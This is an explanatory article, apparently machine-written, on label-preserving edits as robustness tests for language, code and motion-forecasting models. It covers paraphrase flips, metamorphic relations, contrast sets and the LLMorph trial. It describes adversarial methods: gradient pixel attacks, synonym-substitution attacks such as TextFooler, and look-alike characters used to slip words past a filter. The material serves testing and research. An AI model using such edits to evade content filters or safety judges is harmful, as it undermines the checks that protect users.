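# Label-preserving edits as tests for language models, code models and driving models

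## Background: edits that should not change the answer, and why pixels are different

A label-preserving edit changes the input of a machine-learning model without changing the correct output, called the *label*. Examples include rephrasing a question, renaming a variable in a program, and deleting an irrelevant parked car from a recorded traffic scene. The label may be a category, an answer, or the path a vehicle actually took. Researchers use these edits as tests by running the model on the original input and then on the edited one. If the output changes, something irrelevant has influenced the model. These inputs are discrete, meaning they consist of separate units (words, code tokens, table rows, road users) that a tester can replace, add, remove or reorder. Much of the theory of robustness testing comes from work on images, where a pixel can become very slightly brighter, and a good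 part of it does not carry over to words.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested language models as judges. Each model read a counselling dialogue and a written rule, then decided whether the counsellor had met the rule, the counsellor had violated it, or the rule did not apply. One rule, written in Korean, demands a closing summary. One version states this plainly and the other uses a double negative, roughly "the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising". For a dialogue that did end with a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, returned "met" for the plain version and "violated" for the double negative. It justified the second verdict by saying that the counsellor *had* summarised, so it read the dialogue correctly but reversed the rule. Six low-cost models gave different verdicts for rules with the same meaning in 11 to 15% of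 cases. Claude drafted all the rules and no person reviewed them, so a few pairs may differ in meaning, though the pair above plainly does not.

The traffic failure comes from *Causal Agents*, in which Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) took recorded driving scenes, had people mark every road user that might have influenced the self-driving car, and deleted all the others. In one scene, the car had turned right, but after the deletions the forecasting model no longer included a right turn among its predictions. A milder edit, deleting only road users that did not move, such as parked cars, changed the models' prediction error by 0.089 metres on average. Some of that change may be justified, because a stationary car can matter, for example by blocking the lane.

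Not every model fails like this. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on paraphrased clinical cases. The models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when given the identical prompt again. The difference was not statistically significant, though paraphrasing may still have a small effect.

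### The tasks

Most of the older work on text uses a few standard tasks. In *sentiment analysis*, the model decides whether a text, typically a film review, expresses a positive or a negative judgment. In *natural language inference*, it decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. "A man is playing the guitar" entails "A man is making music" but neither entails nor contradicts "The man is famous". This task became a well-known case of models being right for the wrong reason. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey, recounts findings that models could often pick the label from the hypothesis alone. In *question answering*, the label is a piece of text or a number, so the tester also has to decide when two answers count as the same. For example, a grader that treats 0.25 and 1/4 as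 different will wrongly report failures.

*Motion forecasting* means predicting the next few seconds of a road user's path from past positions and a map. The road user in question is the target agent, also called the ego agent when it is the self-driving car itself. A driver approaching a junction may go straight on or turn, so models put out several candidate paths, and the usual error measure gives credit for the best of them. With K candidates and T time steps, where p(k,t) is the position on candidate path k at step t and q(t) is the true position,

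minADE = the smallest value, over k = 1 … K, of (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p(k,t) − q(t)‖.

It is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest predicted one. Roelofs and colleagues used six candidate paths. For comparison with the 0.089 metres above, their models had errors of 0.25 to 0.90 metres on the original scenes.

### The definition

Write x for an input, y(x) for its label and f(x) for the model's output. An edit T is label-preserving for x if

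y(T(x)) = y(x),

and the model passes on x if

f(T(x)) = f(x).

If the second equation fails while the first holds, the result is a *flip*. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state the pass condition this way for paraphrased questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*, and Roelofs and colleagues give an equivalent condition for deleted road users. A test that passes only if the output is unchanged is called an invariance test. It checks the simplest kind of metamorphic relation, which is software testers' term for a rule linking the outputs for related inputs.

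Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Rewriting a question about the capital of France in a casual tone doesn't change its answer, but it would change the correct output of a model that classifies texts by formality. So "label-preserving" and "meaning-preserving" are different properties, as Wang and colleagues point out. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage changes what the passage means, but not the answer to a question about the rest of it.

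The equation also compares labels, which can differ even when the words of the output are the same. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 138 insurance disputes, each in nine wordings, including "is John covered?" and "is John not covered?". Answering "yes" to both gives opposite verdicts. One small Llama model split its verdicts five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, which is the split that results from always answering "yes", or "A" where the wording offered lettered options. By the definition, the model flipped constantly, even though its output may hardly have varied.

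Many language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so f(x) is not strictly a fixed value and some flips may be due to chance. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore rerun the unedited prompt and subtract the rate at which the reruns disagree from the flip rate.

### Consistency and correctness

The pass condition does not depend on y, so a tester can apply it to inputs whose label nobody knows. If the edit preserved the label and the two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. Han and Kim use this to get a lower bound on error without an answer key. If a share r of pairs flips, at least r/2 of all verdicts are wrong, because each flipped pair contains at least one wrong verdict. Their models flipped on 14.1% of the pairs of plain and negated Korean rules, so the error rate is at least 7%, provided that the pairs are equivalent.

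Consistent answers do not guarantee any level of accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording passes every time. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrases of short factual questions and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grade varied between wordings for only 4% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and for 30% with GPT-4.1. But the Llama model answered fewer than 1% of the original questions correctly and declined to answer 96% of them, whereas GPT-4.1 answered 38% correctly.

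Purushothama and colleagues found a cruder version, in which three of their models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes under the plain yes-or-no wording. Most human respondents found the loss covered in 84 of those disputes and not covered in 54. They compare such models to a stopped clock. A tester could rewrite the disputes without ever changing these models' verdicts, and would learn nothing from the perfect score.

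### What pixels allow and words do not

To a computer a photograph is a long list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual robustness test fixes a small budget ε, for example 8/255 of the brightness range, and admits every image x′ such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

This set is a norm ball around x, where the norm is the largest change to any single value. Other norms count the changed pixels or measure straight-line distance. The model is robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball.

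Searching the ball is easy, because the model's output varies smoothly with the pixels. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For each pixel value the gradient of L gives the direction, brighter or darker, that does damage. The simplest attack computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in its bad direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

If L is roughly linear near x, with slope wᵢ for value i, the attack raises L by about ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). This sum has 150,528 terms, so it can be large even when each term is tiny. No value moves by more than 8 levels out of 255, and a person comparing the two pictures will usually see no difference.

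Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, because no word lies 8/255 of the way from "good" to another word. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) uses the review "the movie was good" as an example. Inserting "not" reverses its label, while replacing the whole review with "an enjoyable thriller" keeps the label even though every word is different. A reader will notice either change, so people who test models on text can't require edits to be invisible. They have to require instead that an edit preserve the meaning, or at least the label.

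A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and gradients can be computed with respect to those numbers. Many researchers have therefore drawn norm balls around embeddings, where a norm ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a vector. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska raise several objections to this practice. Almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no word, so a gradient step nearly always ends at a point that no sentence could produce. An attempt to prove the model safe can fail on one of these points even if all the real substitutes for "movie", such as "film", "flick" and "cinema", are harmless. Closeness is also a poor guide to whether a swap preserves the label. Embeddings place words according to the contexts in which they occur, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so they can end up close together even though swapping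 them can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

Without a useful gradient the tester has to try candidates, and there are many. Take a sentence of 20 words and allow eight substitutes for each. Every position then has nine options, the original word included, which makes

9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

variants. A model that processed a billion of them per second would need about 385 years. And this counts only one-for-one substitutions, leaving out insertions, reorderings and full rewrites.

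The space of sentences is harder to search than the space of images, although it is far smaller. The 8/255 ball around the photograph allows up to 17 values for each of 150,528 numbers, so it holds up to 17^150,528 images, a number with about 185,000 digits. The gradient can still guide a search through that space in a few steps. For sentences, it gives at best a hint about which word to swap, so testers have had to develop separate search methods for word substitution.

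### The norm ball is an assumption about labels

Images may seem to have one clear advantage left, namely that a small enough change to a picture cannot change what it shows. But this too is an assumption. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made it explicit and showed where it breaks down. They separate two faults. A model is over-sensitive if its output changes although the label stays, and over-invariant if its output stays although the label changes:

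- over-sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x) while y(x′) = y(x)
- over-invariance: f(x′) = f(x) while y(x′) ≠ y(x)

The ordinary norm-ball test looks only for the first fault, and it takes y(x′) = y(x) for granted throughout the ball.

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5. They then examined another group's classifier, which was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 of the brightness range. They altered digits within that limit and asked 40 people what they saw. On 100 images altered by an automatic procedure, the classifier's output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people now gave only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12%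 of the time. The proof behind the guarantee was sound, but for many of these images it guaranteed that the classifier would keep giving the original label after the digit had changed.

Training classifiers to withstand small pixel changes made them worse at detecting when such changes altered the digit. When the altered images differed from the originals in only a few pixels, and people agreed that the digit had changed, an undefended classifier gave the new label 80% of the time. A model built to withstand changes to a few pixels did so 38% of the time.

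The reason is that the distance does not match the labels. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. If the budget is below ε*, the model may still fail on larger changes that are harmless. If it is above ε*, the model has to ignore at least one change that matters. A better distance would solve this by placing every input with the same label as x closer to x than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had it could classify every new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

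How much this matters in practice depends on the budget. A change of 0.4 per pixel is about 13 times as large as 8/255. The cases that Tramèr and colleagues cite for natural images also start higher, at 16/255, where a carefully chosen pattern can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, although random noise of the same size does not. At 8/255 the assumption that the edit preserves the label is much safer, but it is still a claim about what people see, which the norm does not measure.

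In text, even one edit can change the label. We can measure the distance between two texts by the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. "The movie was not good" is one edit away from "the movie was good" and has the opposite label, while "an enjoyable thriller" is four edits away and has the same label. Any limit on distance that allows "an enjoyable thriller" therefore also allows "the movie was not good". Testers of discrete inputs instead list particular kinds of edit and argue, for each kind, that it preserves the label.

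The two faults carry over, though, and an invariance test detects only over-sensitivity. Weng and colleagues, who study models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely, point out that a judge that ignored the written safety policy would pass any test made of reworded policies. So they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and nearly always in the expected direction, so the judges were evidently using the policy. Yet rewrites that kept the policy's content still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun noise, which is harder to excuse in a model that responds to that content. The study of clinical decisions included a similar control, in which decisions changed sharply when the researchers reversed the ethical valence of the case.

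### Traffic scenes are mixed

A recorded traffic scene is partly continuous, like an image, and partly discrete, like a sentence. It contains each road user's position, velocity and heading at every tenth of a second. These quantities are continuous, so a tester can shift a car by five centimetres or add noise like that of a sensor, and gradients work much as they do for pixels. The set of road users is discrete, because a cyclist is either in the scene or not. In the data that Roelofs and colleagues used, each road user has a marker showing when its measurements are valid, and a tester can remove a road user by switching its marker off for the whole recording.

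Roelofs and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with language. A forecasting model receives road users as separate entries, as a language model receives words, so label-preserving edits are easier to construct than they are for photographs, where removing an irrelevant object means repainting whatever was behind it. As with text, the size of an edit doesn't show whether the answer should change. Deleting the one pedestrian on the crossing ahead may change what the driver ought to do, while deleting forty cars from a distant car park should not. A *non-causal agent* is a road user whose removal would not change the target agent's path, and deleting one is the traffic counterpart of a paraphrase. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer forecasting models, where many surrounding road users make the predictions worse and removing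 a single one can markedly improve them.

Driving models raise two complications that have no close equivalent in sentiment analysis. First, the output is continuous, so two predictions will hardly ever match exactly, and testers measure how far the output or its error has moved instead of requiring equality. Second, it is harder to check that the edit preserves the label. A reader can compare a text with its paraphrase and judge whether they ask the same thing, but the driver's path was recorded in the original scene, with everybody in it. Nobody drove the edited scene, so the claim that y(T(x)) = y(x) is a judgment about what the driver would have done on an emptier road.

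## Deciding what must stay the same

Right answers to compare a model's outputs with are scarce, so a tester starts by writing down the rule that the outputs have to obey. Software testers call any means of telling right outputs from wrong ones an *oracle*. The usual oracle for a language model is a set of examples that people have labelled, but testers can't use it to check outputs for sentences that nobody has labelled, which is known as the *oracle problem*.

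*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test ordinary software when the correct output is hard to confirm. In one example, a program that finds the shortest route between two points of a network returns a distance of 34 from c to a. In a large network, nobody can confirm this without solving the whole problem again. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must also be 34, so the tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the two results. If they differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

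A second run can also expose a bug when the first run's output was correct. Another of their programs searches a sorted list by repeated halving, but whenever it moves to the upper half, it skips one entry too many. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position 6 but reports that the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, are not in the list.

The rule linking the runs is a metamorphic relation. For two inputs it has the form

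R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs stand in the relation R_in, the outputs must stand in the relation R_out. In the network example, x₂ is x₁ with the endpoints swapped, and the two distances must be equal. In a paraphrase test, x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and the two answers must agree. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, stress that the relation has to be a necessary condition of correct behaviour. With y(x) for the label of x, this means that the labels themselves must obey it:

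R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(y(x₁), y(x₂)).

If the correct labels for both inputs obey the rule, a model that breaks it must have labeled at least one input wrong. Otherwise, a violation may be a false alarm.

The method is attractive because it saves work. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) points out that a tester writes a rule once and can then apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them. Even so, researchers were slow to apply the method to natural language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched the literature back to 1998 and found no paper from before 2018 that set out such rules for natural language.

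### Kinds of rule

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the idea into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Some of its tests still need labels. The tester fills in a template to get simple sentences such as "I didn't love the food", whose sentiment is obvious, and counts the mistakes. A commercial sentiment model from Google got 76.4% of these negated sentences wrong. The other tests compare two outputs and need no labels. Their rules come in three kinds:

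- **The output stays the same**, f(x₂) = f(x₁). Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment. Google's model failed 20.8% of the time.
- **The output moves in a known direction**, for example s(x₂) ≤ s(x₁), where s is a sentiment score. Adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive. When the researchers added negative phrases of this sort, the score from Google's model rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.
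- **The output changes in a known way.** "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates. If the tester replaces England with Turkey in only one of them, they no longer are.

These figures date from late 2019 and describe models that are now outdated, but the same kinds of rule are still used. Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a competing sentiment model. The team had already tested the model extensively but still found many previously unknown bugs.

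Requiring identical outputs is too strict for free text, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual substitute, which is to require that the answers' similarity score exceed some threshold θ. The paper also introduces rules that start from more than one original input. For example, if a model rates review A as more positive than review B, it should still do so after the tester appends the same sentence to both. The tester doesn't need to know whether that sentence is positive. From 10,605 film reviews, the researchers formed more than 112 million pairs, and the sentiment model they tested broke the rule in at most 10% of them, depending on the sentence appended. The model classified one review as negative even though it praises a director as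 "surprisingly brilliant", and that review never took part in a violation.

A rule can also be plainly wrong. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that adding a negation should reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. Its example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?". But "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so the right answer to both questions is "no", and a model that answers both correctly fails the test.

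### The same edit in different tasks

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task, and so does the kind of rule that applies. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes edits that preserve the label from "sibylvariant" edits, which change it in a knowable way. It gives random word insertion as an example of an edit that can do either.

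If a tester inserts a stray "of" before "interest" in "The central bank raised interest rates", a model that classifies news by topic should still label the sentence economics, but a model that classifies grammaticality should change its label from acceptable to unacceptable. In natural language inference, the effect depends on which word the tester inserts and where. For example, the premise "A man is playing the guitar" entails the hypothesis "A man is making music". Adding "outdoors" to the premise preserves the entailment, but adding it to the hypothesis makes the label neutral, since the man may be indoors. Adding "not" to the hypothesis produces a contradiction. The tester therefore can't assume that a random insertion will preserve an inference label or that it will change it, and has to restrict which words are inserted or edit only one of the two sentences.

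Changing the tense has equally varied effects. "The bank raised rates yesterday" and "The bank raises rates yesterday" have the same topic, but only the first is grammatical. In inference, "A man was playing the guitar" does not entail that a man is making music now. The catalogue compiled by Cho and colleagues has a tense rule for sentiment analysis that requires the output to stay the same, and another for yes-or-no questions that requires it to change. The rule for questions is not always right either, because the answer to both "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Was Paris the capital of France?" is yes. Cho and colleagues applied the same-output rule to inference, question answering and relation extraction and counted 10% of cases as failures, though some of those may well be correct changes of answer.

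Whether the output should stay the same also depends on its form. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the same-output rule with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". This example works if the model can only answer positive, neutral or negative. If the model returns a score, the score should rise, because "excellent" is stronger than "good". Cho and colleagues make the same point about replacing "great" with "superb".

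### Edits that should change the answer

A model that never changes its answer passes every invariance test, so each such test also needs a set of edits that change the right answer.

A directional test doesn't always catch a model that gives every input the same answer. A model that always answers "positive" passes the test with "You are lame.", because that test counts a failure only if the score goes up. To catch such a model, the correct answer has to change, as it does in the test about England and Turkey. Ribeiro and colleagues ran both kinds of test on BERT and RoBERTa models that judged whether two questions were duplicates. When the testers changed the same name in both questions, which should not matter, the models failed in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. When they changed the name in only one question, the models failed in 35.1% and 30.1%. Someone who had run only the invariance test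 would have concluded that the models handled names fairly well.

A model can benefit from this gap while ignoring only part of the input. In natural language inference, a model that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer however the premise is edited. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports that such a model reached 69% accuracy on a standard test set. The remedy was counterfactual rewriting, in which people revise the premise or the hypothesis so that a different label becomes correct. When a revised premise changes the label and the hypothesis stays the same, a hypothesis-only model must get one of the two versions wrong. After retraining on a mixture of original and revised pairs, the hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell to 44%. A model that read both sentences, trained on 500,000 original pairs, also did worse on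 the rewrites. It scored 90.4% on the originals, 74.3% on revised hypotheses and 54.3% on revised premises.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. A *contrast set* consists of an existing test item and a few versions of it that experts have edited slightly, usually in ways that change the label. In one item, an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once she was picked". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right, including the original, and Gardner and colleagues call the share of sets passed *contrast consistency*. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on sets in which the label changes, although it may get half of the individual items right.

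They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results are:

| Dataset and task | Score on original items | Score on edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

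To check whether the edited items were harder than the originals, the researchers asked colleagues who hadn't written them to answer items from four of the datasets. On IMDb, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. The largest human drop was 6.8 points, on a dataset that tests tracing which person a passage refers to. The model dropped 15.1 points on that dataset.

Companion edits take more work than paraphrases. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes for most items, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. They argued that automation would be difficult because a program that can reliably edit a text so that its label changes usually has to be able to do the task already. This may be why language researchers have studied over-invariance less than over-sensitivity. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) notes this imbalance and calls the two faults *obstinacy* and *fickleness*.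 Contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but cannot certify that it has none, because they contain only a few of the possible edits.

### What half a million tests found

Cho and colleagues ran the largest trial of metamorphic rules on language models. They screened 1,024 papers, kept the 44 that stated explicit rules for natural language, and extracted 191 distinct rules covering 24 tasks. The online version, *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, lists 32 rules for sentiment analysis, 24 for translation and one for plagiarism detection. The most common requirement is that the output stay the same, and the second most common is that it differ.

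They implemented 36 of the rules in a tool, LLMorph, and applied them to question answering from a passage, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text). For each task they drew 1,000 items from a standard dataset. Ordinary code made simple edits, such as typing errors, and a language model wrote paraphrases and other complex edits. In one example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a passage states that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question is which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which is right because the passage doesn't say. After the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque".

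The researchers ran 561,267 test groups, each consisting of one or more original inputs and their edited versions. They tested three models, all now old: GPT-4 (version 1106), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, the outputs broke the group's rule in 18% of groups: 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes.

Failure rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%, partly because some rules are more demanding than others. Two inference rules had failure rates that rounded to zero. Under one of them, if A entails B and B entails C, the model must not find that A contradicts C. Two of the three possible answers satisfy this rule, including "neutral", which would be wrong. The rule with an 80% failure rate swaps two entities in a one-way relation and requires the model to output the opposite relation, such as "child of" instead of "parent of". Failure rates also tended to be above average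 for rules that required a different answer. The rate was 39% after removing keywords and 27% after adding a negation, though a correct, unchanged answer would also count as a failure if the edit changed too little to alter the label.

The researchers examined 937 of the reported failures by hand (967 by the count in their results section) and found that about 62% were genuine faults. The most common cause of false alarms was the edit itself. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could hardly be expected to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMorph treats two free-text answers as the same if their similarity score is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4, so a pair scoring 0.6 fails whether the rule requires the answers to match or to differ. The software also counted "unknown"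 and a longer sentence with the same meaning as a disagreement. In relation extraction, it did the same with "son" and "successor", although both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. Between 0% and 70% of the reported failures were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task.

Multiplying the two averages gives

0.18 × 0.62 ≈ 0.11,

or real failures in about 11% of the groups. This is only a rough figure, because the researchers checked three failures from each combination of model, task and rule, however many failures that combination had produced. A rule with thousands of failures therefore counted no more towards the 62% than a rule with a handful. Suppose there were just two rules with 1,000 groups each, one reporting 300 failures and the other 60. Together they fail 18% of the time. If 40% of the failures are real under the first rule and 84% under the second,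 the average is 62%, but the real failure rate is 8.5%. With the two percentages exchanged it is 13.8%. A proper correction would multiply each rule's failures by that rule's own share of real ones, and three checked cases per combination are too few to estimate those shares well.

Chance also affects whether a group fails. The researchers reran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They did not rerun the groups that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed in another run.

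Because the datasets came with labels, Cho and colleagues could also compare the rules with an ordinary accuracy test on the original inputs. The approximate shares of all groups were:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Rule violated | 11% | 10% |

The accuracy test missed the 11% of cases in which the model answered the original correctly and then broke the rule. Breaking the rule usually means the model got the edited input wrong, but some of these cases must be false alarms, so the true share of missed errors is smaller. The edits help more by adding inputs than by removing the need for labels. If the original has a label and the edit preserves it, the edited input has the same label, so an accuracy test on the edited inputs would have caught the same errors.

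Testing without labels misses many errors. The original answer was wrong in 37% of groups, but the rules flagged only about a quarter of these, because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the edited version wrong in the same way. In relation extraction, the number of wrong answers according to the datasets' labels is probably too high, since the researchers kept only one of several correct relations for each item.

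With a false-alarm rate this high, a single failure rate is hard to interpret, but a change in it can still be informative. Terragni recommends that developers write five to ten rules for their own system, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watch for a rise in failures. If false alarms stay roughly constant between versions, they cancel out of the comparison. That assumption is reasonable for class labels but less so for free text, because a new model can raise the failure rate just by wording its answers differently.

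## Building edits to text

Testers can edit a text by changing letters, swapping words, rearranging or rewriting sentences, adding sentences, or altering only the layout. Take this film review, whose sentiment is positive and whose only praise is "never boring":

> A new director tells a sad story. The film is long, but it is never boring.

The table applies each kind of edit to the review and shows only the sentence that changed.

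| Kind of edit | Result | Still positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | A new director tells a sad stroy. | Yes |
| Look-alike character | The film is long, but it is never b0ring. | Yes |
| Dropped letter | The film is long, but it is ever boring. | No |
| Thesaurus synonym | The movie is long, but it is never boring. | Yes |
| Thesaurus synonym | A new director tells a pathetic story. | Doubtful |
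| Nearby word vector | The film is long, but it is never interesting. | No |
| Masked language model | The film is long, but it is never exciting. | No |
| Active to passive | A sad story is told by a new director. | Yes |
| Clause order | The film is never boring, but it is long. | Doubtful |
| Back-translation | The film is long, but never boring. | Yes |
| Free paraphrase | The film is long, though not especially boring. | Doubtful |
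| Added sentence | I saw it on a Tuesday. | Yes |
| Added sentence | I left halfway through. | No |
| Layout | The same words on two lines, under the heading "REVIEW" | Yes |

### Characters

A short program can swap neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, change capitals, or substitute a look-alike character, such as the digit 0 for the letter O. These edits test whether a model handles careless typing, badly scanned pages and words disguised to get past a filter. Most language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or common pieces of words. A misspelling that a reader barely notices can turn one common token into several rare ones.

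The label no longer holds when a misspelling makes a word unreadable, like the "apitpul" of Chile in the trial by Cho and colleagues, or turns it into a different word. Changing "never" to "ever" by dropping one letter can turn praise in a review into a complaint. A tester can prevent most of these errors by leaving negations unchanged and rejecting any misspelling that is in the dictionary.

### Words

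Replacing a word with a synonym tests whether the model's prediction depends on particular words. The oldest source of synonyms is a thesaurus, usually WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Replacing "film" with "movie" preserves the label, but many words have several senses, and a synonym for one sense may not fit another. "Pathetic" can replace "sad" in "a sad excuse", but in "a sad story" it turns a description into an insult.

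A program can find substitutes without a hand-made dictionary by taking the words whose vectors, the embeddings described earlier, lie closest to the original word's. These often include antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) found that, on average, strongly contrasting words shared their contexts even more than synonyms did. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

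That last example comes from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, who also proposed a repair. They take lists of known synonyms and antonyms and move the vectors to fit them. Let d(u, w) be one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors of u and w, so that it is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The method minimises the sum of three penalties:

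- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d(u, w)), which disappears once the vectors are at least at right angles
- for each pair of synonyms, d(u, w), which disappears when they point the same way
- for each pair of original neighbours, max(0, d_new(u, w) − d_old(u, w)), which discourages the method from pulling them apart without reason.

Correcting the word vectors with 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correction removed the antonyms, but "afford" is a verb and not a synonym. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that uses these corrected vectors to find candidate replacement words.

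A masked language model such as BERT learns by filling in blanks. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) masked part of a text and used BERT to propose replacements or insertions, which made the edited sentences more grammatical than those from earlier methods. But masking hides the word whose meaning the edit has to preserve, and BERT ranks candidates by how probable they are in that position, not by whether they mean the same as the original. If "boring" is masked in "The film is long, but it is never boring", "exciting" fits the grammar and the topic equally well.

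In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate 100 substitutions from each of four attack methods. The workers saw each substitution in context and scored, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that it preserved the meaning.

| Method | Source of substitutes | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
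|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Corrected word vectors | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 1.85 | 3% |

Errors also accumulate with each substitution. If a share p of substitutions preserves meaning, the probability that all i substitutions in a text do so is roughly pⁱ. For TextFooler, where p is 0.24, the probability for three substitutions is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that at most about 4% of the successful attacks by any of the four methods preserved meaning.

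Jin and colleagues had reported that their edits did preserve meaning. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the way the question was asked explains the difference, because people comparing two long texts that differ in a few words tend to call them similar, whereas these workers saw the changed word highlighted. The ratings still make synonym replacement in general look worse than it is. All four methods search for substitutions that make the model fail, which favours bad synonyms, and a substitution can change the meaning of a review without changing its sentiment.

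### Sentences and layout

To rearrange a sentence, a program parses it and applies a grammatical rule, such as turning active into passive or moving a clause to the front. This tests whether the model still recognises who did what when the order changes. A faulty rule that swaps subject and object without changing the verb reverses who did what, which may not affect sentiment but will invalidate a question about the facts. Clause order can also affect sentiment. Writers tend to put the point they want to stress after "but", so "never boring, but it is long" ends on a complaint. Moving a clause to produce "Although the film is long, it is never boring" avoids this.

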